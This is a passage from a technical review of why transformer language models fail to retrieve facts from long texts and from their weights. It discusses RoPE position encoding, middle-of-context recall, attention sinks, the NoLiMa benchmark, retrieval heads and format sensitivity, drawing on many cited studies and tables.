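More values also made the texts longer, so Wang and Sun ran a fixed-length version that kept the same stream and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46. Neither length nor the number of rivals can explain this drop, because the stream was the same and each category had at least 124 earlier values in both cases. The model could find the latest value among many older ones, but could not do this for dozens of categories in one answer.

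*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes such errors to the fact that standard attention has no mechanism for suppressing outdated entries, and proposes to remedy this with a memory process modelled on sleep. A transformer can still use position to favour the latest entry, as the hand-built flip-flop model did, but the score differences are small when many entries compete.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both, but with 300 it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model scored higher overall on first values. If older entries were simply harder to reach, models should have recalled the latest values better.

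When models failed to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were other values from the same category, 43% were missing answers, and only 0.2% were invented values. When each category had few values, the wrong values came mostly from near the start of the stream. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early positions gain influence because every later position can attend back to them, which Liu and colleagues also proposed as an explanation for flip-flop errors. Neither interference study measured attention, so this explanation remains a guess.

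Some of the largest gaps may not reflect memory. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones, out of a maximum of about 188. A model would score 22.0 if it were perfect with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. Such a sudden collapse looks more like a failure to give a usable answer than like gradual interference. At the other extreme, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3, so not all current models strongly prefer early values.

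## How position encoding limits retrieval at a distance

In the earlier passport example, the query matched the evidence equally well wherever the evidence appeared. In most current models, the attention score also depends on the distance between the query and the key. Models need this information because word order changes meaning. But rotary position encoding (RoPE), the usual way to supply it, can weaken or even reverse a match between distant positions.

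### Fast and slow rotations

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before computing a score, the model rotates the arrow of pair i at position p by the angle p × ωᵢ, where

ωᵢ = B^(−2i/d)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and B is the base, a constant that the developers choose. The first pair rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair rotates more slowly. For a query m tokens after a key, the score becomes

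s = (A₀ cos(mω₀ + φ₀) + A₁ cos(mω₁ + φ₁) + …) / √d

where Aᵢ is the product of the two arrows' lengths and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. The content of the two positions sets Aᵢ and φᵢ, and position enters only through the distance m. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) checked this on 21 models that use RoPE or ALiBi, another encoding based on distance. Shifting the position numbers without changing the distances altered only 40 of 948,000 answers, whereas the hidden filler described earlier stretched the distances themselves.

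Suppose that a query arrow and a key arrow both have length 1 and point the same way before rotation. With a base of 500,000 and 128 entries, as in Llama 3 models, the fastest and slowest of the 64 pairs add these amounts to the sum:

| Pair | Rotation at 100 tokens | Contribution | Rotation at 10,000 tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 15.9 turns | 0.86 | 1,591.5 turns | −0.95 |
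| Slowest | 0.014 degrees | 1.00 | 1.4 degrees | 1.00 |

The fast pair supports the match at 100 tokens, opposes it at 10,000, and supports it again at 10,003, with a contribution of 0.99. No choice of arrows makes this pair helpful at every distance. The slow pair supports the match almost equally at all these distances, so a head can use it to find a fact without knowing where the fact is. But the slow pair can't be used to distinguish a distance of 10,000 tokens from 10,001. Making that distinction requires faster pairs, which suit heads that attend to a token at a fixed distance, such as the previous token.

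Raising the base slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions except the first. With a base of 10,000, as in Llama 2, the slowest pair would turn 66 degrees over 10,000 tokens, and its contribution would fall to 0.40. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with too small a base can still predict the next word well in long texts while losing the ability to retrieve facts from them.

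### Which rotations retrieval depends on

If fast pairs can't support a match over varying distances, trained models should rely on the slow ones. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, first tested this with a single attention head that learned to look up values by their keys. With RoPE, the head gave the fast dimensions small weights. Removing those dimensions barely affected its performance, while removing the slow ones greatly increased its errors. Neither pattern appeared in a head trained without RoPE.

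They then masked dimensions in the retrieval heads of full-sized models. The question-answering test supplied 20 documents, one of which held the answer. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dimensions masked (of 128) | Finding a passkey | Answer in document 1 | Answer in document 10 | Answer in document 20 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
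| 32 fastest | 100 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 59.5 |
| 16 slowest | 0 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 0.9 |
| 32 slowest | 0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 0.4 |

With the 16 slowest dimensions masked, the model could still use the document right before the question but not the earlier ones, as we would expect if slow rotations carry matches over long distances. But the score on the mathematics problems, which are short, fell almost to zero, so the slow dimensions must do more than carry matches over long distances. The fast dimensions sometimes matter too. Masking the 32 fastest lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 81.8 to 72.5.

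Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the masking with stricter controls. The test hid a random five-character code in 4,096 tokens of text from old books. Bayram set dimensions to zero in the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B and measured how often the model recalled the code:

| Dimensions zeroed (of 128) | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
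| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

The 32 slowest dimensions form 16 pairs, and no pair rotates more than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens. In three other controls, Bayram zeroed the 16 fastest dimensions, the 16 with the largest query weights, or the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. Recall stayed at 1.00 in all three. Prediction of ordinary text also barely worsened in OLMo-2, though it worsened about ten times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

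The slow dimensions mattered for retrieval in all five models Bayram tested, but the size of the effect is hard to compare between them. In Mistral-7B, zeroing these dimensions in 31% of the retrieval heads lowered recall by less than one point, while zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 69 points. One control also failed in Mistral, because zeroing the same dimensions in other heads reduced recall to zero. The control worked when Bayram used a stricter copying score to identify the retrieval heads.

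Llama-2-7B, with a RoPE base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and three models with larger bases had more. Llama-3.1-8B had 47 and OLMo-2-7B had 87, both with a base of 500,000, while Qwen2.5-7B had 59 with a base of 1,000,000. These models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

Bayram worked alone, used one artificial task and compressed the models' weights to 8 bits. Most runs used 4,096 tokens and a single random seed. Like masking heads, the damage done in both studies shows what retrieval depends on but not why an intact model makes errors.

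### A proof of failure and the models that succeed

Whether a pair counts as slow depends on the length of the text. The slowest pair completes a full turn after about 2.6 million tokens with a base of 500,000, and after about 54,000 with a base of 10,000. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to attention scores as texts keep growing.

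In this argument, the query and key are fixed and the distance between them is random. A pair of dimensions that has rotated through many full turns is then about as likely to raise the attention score as to lower it, so the sum over many such pairs behaves like random noise with a mean near zero. As the text gets longer, more pairs contribute noise and fewer provide a steady match.

Suppose the evidence and a distractor are equally far from the question. The slow pairs give the evidence a steady score margin, and the fast pairs add noise to that margin with a standard deviation of 1. If the margin is 2, the distractor scores higher than the evidence at 2.3% of distances. This rises to 31% with a margin of 0.5 and 50% with no margin.

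Du and colleagues proved that the failure rate approaches this 50% limit in two cases. In the first, a key that outscores another at one distance may score lower than it at a different distance. In the second, a nearby key becomes no more likely to outscore a much more distant one. They also proved that a score can stay exactly the same when a key moves or a different token replaces it, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Raising the base makes it easier to tell tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart.

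Yet models with RoPE do retrieve facts from long texts. In the retrieval-head training experiment described earlier, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 95 out of 100 on recall tasks with 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1 uses a RoPE base of 500,000 and slows the rotation of its slowest pairs by a further factor of eight. About 18 of the 64 pairs therefore turn by less than a quarter of a circle over 128,000 tokens, so the model is still far from the proof's limit.

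*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) explains that the 2026 proof assumes no rotation frequency dominates the score. Some of the proof's estimates also compare a key with an idealised reference key rather than one from a trained model. Retrieval heads seem to violate the first assumption, since the masking experiments found that retrieval depends mostly on a few slow dimensions. Du and colleagues report that combining several heads and layers does not overcome the limits, but the high recall scores show that simple lookups can still work at the context lengths models now use.

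Wu, Du and Peng, two of whom worked on the original proof, dropped the assumption about frequencies and found a more limited trade-off. For a given comparison between two keys in one head, there can be a length beyond which the head must either reverse its preference too often or respond too weakly to a shift of one token. That length depends on the rotation frequencies, how much of each error one tolerates and how closely the theory's approximation fits, so no single limit applies to all models.

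The researchers then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in 5–10% of the heads, without retraining, on 49 task settings. The best adjustment improved accuracy in 63% of the settings for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 points, and in 65% for Llama-3.1-8B, by up to 25 points. These figures overstate the benefit because the researchers picked the best of several adjustments after seeing the results. Llama's 25-point gain came from 3 more correct answers out of 12.

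In a more informative test, with 150 questions about earlier topics in a conversation, making the fast pairs 1.5 times as strong raised Llama's accuracy from 74% to 80%. Making them twice as strong lowered it to 35%, and making them 2.5 times as strong lowered it to 0%.

### Why the middle is hard to recall

Models often have most trouble with facts in the middle of a text. Distance alone can't explain this, because it would make facts at the start the hardest to find. In Chiang and Yogatama's test, the unaltered OLMo-2-7B answered 59% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first of the 20 documents, 53% when it was in the tenth and 57% when it was in the last. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy instead declined steadily from the first document to the last.

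RoPE may not be needed to produce the dip. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traced a similar pattern in an untrained model to two other parts of the transformer. An untrained model spreads attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones. In a three-token text, each token therefore supplies a third of what the last position receives in the first layer. After two layers, the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the first token has also entered the vectors at the other two positions.

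The second part is the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input vector. If half of each new vector comes from the old one and half from attention, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token now has the least influence.

Chowdhury measured this influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and found the same U-shape. The curves with and without RoPE had a correlation of 0.99. The trained model had the same broad shape, plus sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

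Chowdhury acknowledges that influence on the last position is not the same as accuracy. An untrained model can't retrieve facts at all. In the OLMo-2 training run that Bayram examined, the number of retrieval heads stayed at about 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then more than tripled. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows that neither backward-only attention nor residual connections force a U-shape for every set of weights and data. In trained models, position encoding may also contribute. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combined all three factors in a model of how influence spreads, and its predictions closely matched measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

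The retrieval task a model is trained on also shapes the curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on two memory tests used on people, with lists of 64 words. In free recall, the model had to list all the words in any order. In running span, it had to give only the last one to seven words.

Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and usually began at the start of the list. Those trained on running span favoured the end. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on both tasks together, the U-shape appeared in the models' free recall. GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so the U-shape again arose without it. The Llama model still recalled almost every word, but it now began from either end of the list.

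The preference for the start of the list seems to occur only when the task requires recalling the whole list and the model reads in one direction. A recurrent network trained on free recall also showed this preference. T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, recalled all parts of the list about equally.

### What the first token does

Researchers call the first token an attention sink because it often receives attention when no other token is useful. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in the layers where a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. This harmed free recall but had no significant effect on running span. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared.

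The researchers also disrupted attention to one position at a time in GPT-2 Small. At most positions, this impaired recall only of the word there and those next to it, but at the first token it reduced recall across the entire list. The first token, which acts as an attention sink, therefore supports retrieval far from the start of the list. The Llama model was much less sensitive, with losses mainly near the beginning of the list, so the finding may not extend to larger models.

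A likely reason is that attention weights must sum to one. Without the sink, a head that finds no relevant information must put its weight on other positions, which mixes their contents into the output. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) links the sink's role to rotary encoding. In its account, queries and keys form separate tight clusters, which makes the sink possible. When a text exceeds the training length, the extra rotation disturbs the clusters and the sink stops working properly.

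### Rotating less, or not at all

One remedy is to rotate only some of the dimensions. The unrotated dimensions match queries to keys equally well at every distance, but they carry no information about position. Llama models rotate all dimensions, while GLM-4.5 rotates half and Qwen3-Next rotates a quarter.

Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, trained models with one and eight billion weights from scratch to compare the effects of rotating different shares of the dimensions. Rotating about 10% of the dimensions gave nearly the same training loss (the error in predicting the next token) as rotating all of them. Rotating 4% or none gave a higher loss, and some models without rotation became unstable during training. With training texts of 8,192 tokens, the 10% version began to fall slightly behind those that rotated 25% or more. The tests covered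 training loss and short benchmarks, so they show that partial rotation can do little harm on those measures, but not that it improves retrieval from long texts.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* proposes rotating only some of the dimensions, all of them fast. A fast-rotating pair of dimensions goes through every angle many times even in a short training text, so a longer text introduces no unfamiliar angles. The paper reports that, with this change, models with one and three billion weights handled texts beyond their training length on two long-text benchmarks without further training.

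The more common approach keeps all the rotations but slows some of them, so that the angles in a long text stay within the range seen in training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* finds that this helps when the distances between related words grow with the length of the text, but can fail when they don't. Slower rotation also makes nearby positions harder to tell apart.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, tested one such method, YaRN, on texts up to twice the training length. Without further training, the model predicted the next word well but could not retrieve needles from far back, much as if the oldest part of the text had been cut off. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the slow pairs, which YaRN changes most. Heads that match by content had learned to use those pairs at their original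 speeds, so changing the speeds moved their attention to other tokens, especially at long distances.

DroPE removes position encoding after most of the training is complete. A transformer can still work out the order of tokens because each position attends only backwards, but it learns to do so slowly. At the start of training, all token vectors are similar, so without position encoding, attention is nearly uniform and gives the model little to learn from. RoPE distinguishes positions from the start.

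Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps and then without it for another 2,000, keeping the training texts the same length throughout. The model predicted text as well as one trained with RoPE for all 16,000 steps, and better than one trained without it from the start. Models trained this way also retrieved needles from texts twice as long as their training texts, and did so more accurately than models extended with YaRN or similar methods.

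## When the question and the fact share few words

Position encoding affects how well an attention head can match a question to a distant fact, but the match also depends on what the question and the fact have in common. Suppose a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." That sentence is needed to answer both "Who lives next to the Kiasma museum?" and "Who has been to Helsinki?", and the answer to both is Yuki. The first question repeats most of the sentence, but the second shares only the word "to" with it, so the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki.

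### Matching words and matching meaning

Repeated words are easy to match because a token starts with the same vector wherever it appears. The retrieval heads Ma and colleagues examined relied on these repeats.

The model can match "Helsinki" with "Kiasma" only after it adds information from its weights, either about the museum to the vector at "Kiasma" or about the city to the vector at "Helsinki". Feed-forward layers probably add much of this information, as they do when a model recalls facts about a name. The answer therefore depends on both the weights, which supply the museum's location, and the context, which supplies the name Yuki.

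Ordinary needle tests mostly measure word matching. Lin and colleagues, for example, used the needle "The magic word is", followed by a random string, and asked "What is the magic word?" An attention head can find this needle by looking for the words "magic word".

A weaker match may do no harm until the text is long. Suppose the evidence outscores every other position by 12 when the question repeats the evidence's words and by 8 when it doesn't. With 1,000 positions, the dilution formula gives the evidence a weight of 0.99 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. With 32,000 positions, the weights fall to 0.84 and 0.09.

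### NoLiMa

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, built a needle test in which only about 7% of a question's words appear in the evidence, compared with about 90% in the original needle test. Each needle states one fact about a named character, and the question asks about something that follows from that fact, as in the Helsinki example. Some questions need a second step, such as knowing which region a city is in. The filler is random passages from books, filtered to remove text that might mislead the model or suggest another answer.

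The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested. The short texts had at most 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Short texts | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 29.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, most models in the study scored less than half as high as they did on short texts. Writing out their reasoning before answering did not prevent the decline.

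Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to attention, which has more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long text when no repeated words point to it. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B direct questions that repeated the needle's words, it answered almost all of them correctly even at 32,000 tokens. They also kept the evidence within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened only the text before it. Accuracy still fell, although the evidence was no farther from the question. Dilution explains this better than a problem with position encoding does.

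But they inferred this explanation from accuracy and did not measure attention. A model could attend to the right sentence and still fail to connect the museum with the city. The high scores on short texts show that the models usually knew this connection, but a long text might make it harder to use the connection as well as to find the sentence.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. More recent NoLiMa results come from smaller open models, which still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared several repairs on two of them:

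| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, 4,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.7 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 4.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 29.8 | 13.2 | 23.2 | 2.8 |
| STRING | 38.0 | 26.7 | 35.6 | 7.9 |
| QGPM | 56.5 | 29.1 | 38.0 | 8.3 |

LLMLingua-2, which shortens the text before the model reads it, lowered the scores. STRING replaces the longest distances in the position encoding with shorter ones that were more common in training. QGPM, the paper's own method, adjusts the rotary encoding according to the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 20 points at 4,000 tokens, but the model still lost about half of its score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, much as it did without QGPM.

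Removing most of the text can help more. At 128,000 tokens, Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid model in which only some layers use softmax attention, answered 1.0% of NoLiMa questions correctly. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) split the text into passages of about 140 tokens, ranked them using the model's own internal vectors, and gave the model only the top-ranked ones, which raised its score to 24.83%. Giving the model more passages helped at first because they were more likely to include the evidence, but beyond some number the extra distractors lowered accuracy.

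Kinderman and colleagues also looked for a matching signal in the unmodified model. In each attention layer, they averaged the keys in each passage and the queries in the question, then compared the two averages. Ranking the passages by this comparison placed the evidence higher than chance would, so the queries and keys carry some information about meaning. The comparison does not show how much attention the evidence received when the model answered.

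### Heads that attend from the question to the evidence

The copying score behind the original retrieval heads requires a head to attend to the same token that the model is writing. Zhang and colleagues dropped this requirement in their search for question-focused heads. Their score for a head is

score = (1/|q|) × the sum of aₜⱼ over all question tokens t and evidence tokens j

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question and aₜⱼ is the attention weight from t to j. If a question has four tokens that give the evidence 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 of their attention, the head scores 0.3.

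In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by this score were mostly different from the top 32 copying heads, but the two top-64 lists had 32 heads in common. The two methods therefore differ more in which heads they rank highest than in which heads they identify.

Zhang and colleagues used 16 heads at a time to rank passages from long chat histories. The top five passages included 85.6% of the relevant ones with question-focused heads, 81.5% with copying heads, 73.2% with all heads and 59.8% with random heads. Choosing the heads with the new score but on an ordinary needle test gave 83.4%, so about half of the improvement over copying heads came from the new score and half from choosing the heads on realistic questions.

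These results show that the heads attend to useful passages, but not whether they find them by matching meaning. Realistic questions can share words with their evidence, and the masking experiment that made Llama fail used an ordinary needle test.

A model can also find the right passage and still answer incorrectly. On a test of claims about whole books, the attention heads of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, close to the 98.2% for a model with 70 billion. Given those chapters, the smaller model judged 24.4% of the claims correctly and the larger one 74.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models have more trouble using evidence than finding it.

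### Heads that add to the right answer

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also takes into account what a head does with the text it attends to. For each position j, it calculates

contribution = aⱼ × (u · wⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on the position, wⱼ is the vector the head would output if it attended only there, and u is the vector the model uses to compute the answer's logit. In an illustration from the paper, one head gives a landmark's name 30% of its attention, but its output does not affect the logit for "Yuki", so its contribution is zero. Another gives the name only 8%, but its output strongly favours "Yuki", and its contribution is 1.3.

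The method adds up the contributions from the evidence and subtracts what an equally long stretch of other text contributes on average. Suppose the 12 tokens of evidence contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. On average, 12 of those other tokens contribute 58.3 × 12/2,988, or 0.23, so the head scores 4.47 for that answer.

The copying score almost entirely misses such heads. The highest average score of any head was 0.97 on an ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa. Yuki's name appears in the evidence, so a head could copy it. The low score means heads rarely gave the name their largest attention weight when the model wrote it. Some probably read the name from the vector at "Kiasma" instead, because earlier layers can move information about Yuki to that later position.

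The researchers then disrupted the routing of the top-scoring heads. They replaced each head's queries with an average query, so that the question no longer affected where the head attended, and left its values unchanged. The table shows the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones on 800 NoLiMa tests. Before the change, the overlap was 0.401.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads disrupted | 50 heads disrupted |
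|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score on an ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disrupting random heads left the overlap at 0.358 to 0.402. In five of six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, disrupting the 50 heads that contributed most brought the overlap close to zero. In the sixth, it brought the overlap to about 0.1.

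To test whether disrupting any heads that favour the right answer would make that answer less likely, the researchers disrupted heads that favoured it but drew on text outside the evidence. Performance barely changed. The model could also still do simple arithmetic and answer questions from its weights, such as which country a city is in, when the researchers disrupted the top-scoring heads.

Attention alone identifies many of these heads if the score does not require copying. When the researchers ranked heads only by comparing their attention on the evidence with their attention elsewhere, disrupting the top 50 lowered Qwen3-8B's overlap to 0.148, about halfway between the results for copying heads and for heads chosen by their contribution. In Gemma-3-27B, disrupting 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than disrupting 20 chosen by contribution, with overlaps of 0.118 and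 0.369 respectively. Including each head's output in the score made the method more reliable across models but did not always improve the results.

Disrupting these heads harmed NoLiMa performance most, but it also harmed ordinary needle retrieval in five of the six models, so the heads are not a separate system for meaning. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, disrupting 50 of them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, disrupting copying heads harmed MuSiQue performance more than disrupting these heads did.

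In the Qwen3 models, the highest-scoring heads by this method were all in the last quarter of the layers, while some earlier heads also had high copying scores. Part of this difference may arise because the method measures a head's direct effect on the answer and can miss heads whose output later layers must transform. The researchers checked two models by restoring one head at a time in a run without usable evidence. The most important heads were again mostly in late layers, but only two or three of the top ten matched those from the first method. The group is clearly necessary, but the ranking within it is less certain.

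The experiment gives causal evidence that retrieval by meaning depends on routing in a small set of heads. It does not explain the decline on long texts, because the researchers chose the heads using correct answers on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

### When only the format changes

A model can fail to retrieve a stored item even when the question repeats it exactly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave models a list of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. They wrote the items as UUIDs (identifiers of 32 letters and digits, with hyphens between groups), as plain text without the hyphens, or with "&" in place of each hyphen.

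Replacing the hyphens lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 0.810 to 0.102 in one setting. The best format also depended on the model. Both LLaMA-2 models did best with plain text, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with UUIDs when the list had 40 short items. With 10 longer items, Qwen was more accurate with plain text (0.949) than with UUIDs (0.854).

Qwen tended to be less accurate with formats that split into more tokens (correlation −0.82). Token count can't explain the results for LLaMA-2, whose accuracy varied between separators that produced the same number of tokens.

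Chen and colleagues measured attention in two of the models, using lists of 20 items, and found opposite patterns:

| Model | Attention with plain text | Attention with UUIDs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | More on the middle | Mostly on the start and end |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mostly on the start and end | More even, with more on the middle |

In each model, the format that drew more attention to the middle also had higher accuracy on short items. But the researchers measured attention only from the final token in the last layer, and many retrieval heads are in earlier layers. Attention at the start of the list may also reflect the first token's role as an attention sink. The researchers did not shift attention while keeping the format fixed, so the format could have affected accuracy in some other way.

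Their proposed repair tries several separators and picks the one with the best "attention balance", which they calculate as

balance = 1 − 2 × |μ − 0.5|

where μ is the average position of the attention, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. Even attention gives the maximum balance of 1, but so does attention split equally between the first and last tokens. The measure therefore can't reliably detect neglect of the middle, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

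The repair improved accuracy on a test in which one of ten documents held the answer, with the largest gain in LLaMA-2-7B. Chen and colleagues reported only accuracy for that test. On the 503 questions of LongBench v2, the repair raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, or about one to five questions.

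## Facts in the weights that only some questions reach

Rewording a question can also stop a model from recalling a fact stored in its weights. Several experiments suggest that models learn to retrieve a fact separately from learning the fact itself, so a model can store a fact but recall it for only some questions.

### Learning the route first

Zucchet and colleagues trained their main model, which had eight layers and 44 million weights, on invented biographies of 64,000 people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The training texts stated each of a person's attributes in up to 20 sentence patterns, and the test used five others.

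The model first learned which answers were possible for each attribute, such as which cities could be a birthplace. It then reached the plateau mentioned earlier, where it performed about as well as someone who knew the possible answers but nothing about any individual. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

That plateau disappeared when a new model used a trained model's attention weights. At every step, the researchers replaced the new model's attention weights with those a saved copy of the trained model produced for the same text, so the new model still had to learn every fact itself. They tried this with copies saved at several points in training.

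Copies from later in the plateau allowed faster learning. Copies from very early in training, after 500 or 1,000 of the 16,000 steps, were worse than an untrained model. At that stage the model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, and little to the person's name.

Training may explain this, because after each prediction it sends a correction back along the paths that produced the answer. If little attention goes to the name, little of the correction reaches the feed-forward layers that process the name, where the model stores facts about people.

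This is causal evidence that routing limited how fast a small model could store facts. A recurrent model went through a similar plateau, so the limit is not specific to softmax attention.

Once a model has learned the route for some people, it can use that route for others too. With a population of 128,000, a model trained first on some of the people and then on everyone reached 94.92% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 people learned nearly all their attributes, but would have scored just 63.26% on the full population.

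### What new facts do to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a finished model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

The new biographies could have damaged either the route to the stored facts or the facts themselves. The researchers found that attention to names and to the surrounding words barely changed, and the collapse also occurred in a tiny network with no attention. They therefore attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, whereas the cases discussed later involve damaged long-range routing. But the researchers averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed a change in a few important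 heads.

Further training on people the model had already seen, but only rarely, raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70% without causing the same collapse.

At about the time the model began to learn facts about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It was less confident in these answers than in its answers about people it had learned about. We would expect these wrong answers if the route works for any name, because it would then produce an answer even when the model has stored nothing about the person.

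### Heads that extract irrelevant facts

An attention head can also retrieve a true fact that does not answer the question. In Chughtai and colleagues' study, one head promoted "basketball" when the question was about Michael Jordan's country. In the 2.8-billion-weight model they studied, each such head tends to extract one kind of fact regardless of the question. Its output also depends on what the model has stored about the person, since a head that extracts sports produced none for Stephen Hawking.

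The model can still answer correctly because the heads' outputs add up, as in this invented example. The numbers are contributions to each answer's logit when the prompt asks for Jordan's country:

| Answer | Heads that attend to the name | Heads that attend to the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an unfamiliar wording reduces the relation heads' contribution from 2 to 0.5. The total for "USA" falls to 2.5, and the model answers "basketball", even though attention to the name has not changed. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this prediction. They kept only prompts where the model ranked the right answer in its top ten.

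The routes a model uses to recall facts may run in only one direction. This would help explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is". Training on "A is B" strengthens the route from A to B, but the reverse question needs a route that starts at B.

### Identical training, different recall

In ordinary training, a model learns a fact together with a way of asking for it. If it later fails when the request takes a different form, it may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may not have learned to retrieve it from the new form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates these explanations by training in two stages.

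In one experiment, two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, trained on facts about invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts as statements, labels ("Capital of A: B."), questions, dialogues and instructions. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any difference in how they recalled the new facts had to come from the first stage.

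The table shows the share of 300 new facts that each copy recalled, averaged over eight training runs:

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
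| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |

Both copies had learned the new facts, but when the request looked like an item in a list, one copy recalled 0.0% of them and the other recalled 97.7%. Giving the first copy four times as much training on the new facts left its recall on list-style requests at zero.

The 97.7% overstates how well the second copy generalized, because the list request differs from one of the five trained forms only by the dash at the start. On the two requests that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any trained form, the second copy recalled less than a quarter of the facts. It had learned to retrieve capitals only for certain kinds of request.

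What the model learned in the first stage did not depend on the particular facts. When that stage used the label form but gave every country the wrong capital, the model still recalled 63.9% of the new capitals from the list request. When it taught currencies instead, the model recalled 90.0% of them.

Jang and colleagues also tried writing only 5% of the new facts in the five forms and leaving the rest as statements. With the list request, recall of the remaining facts rose from zero to 38.1%. Rewording the same 5% as different statements raised it to only 0.3%.

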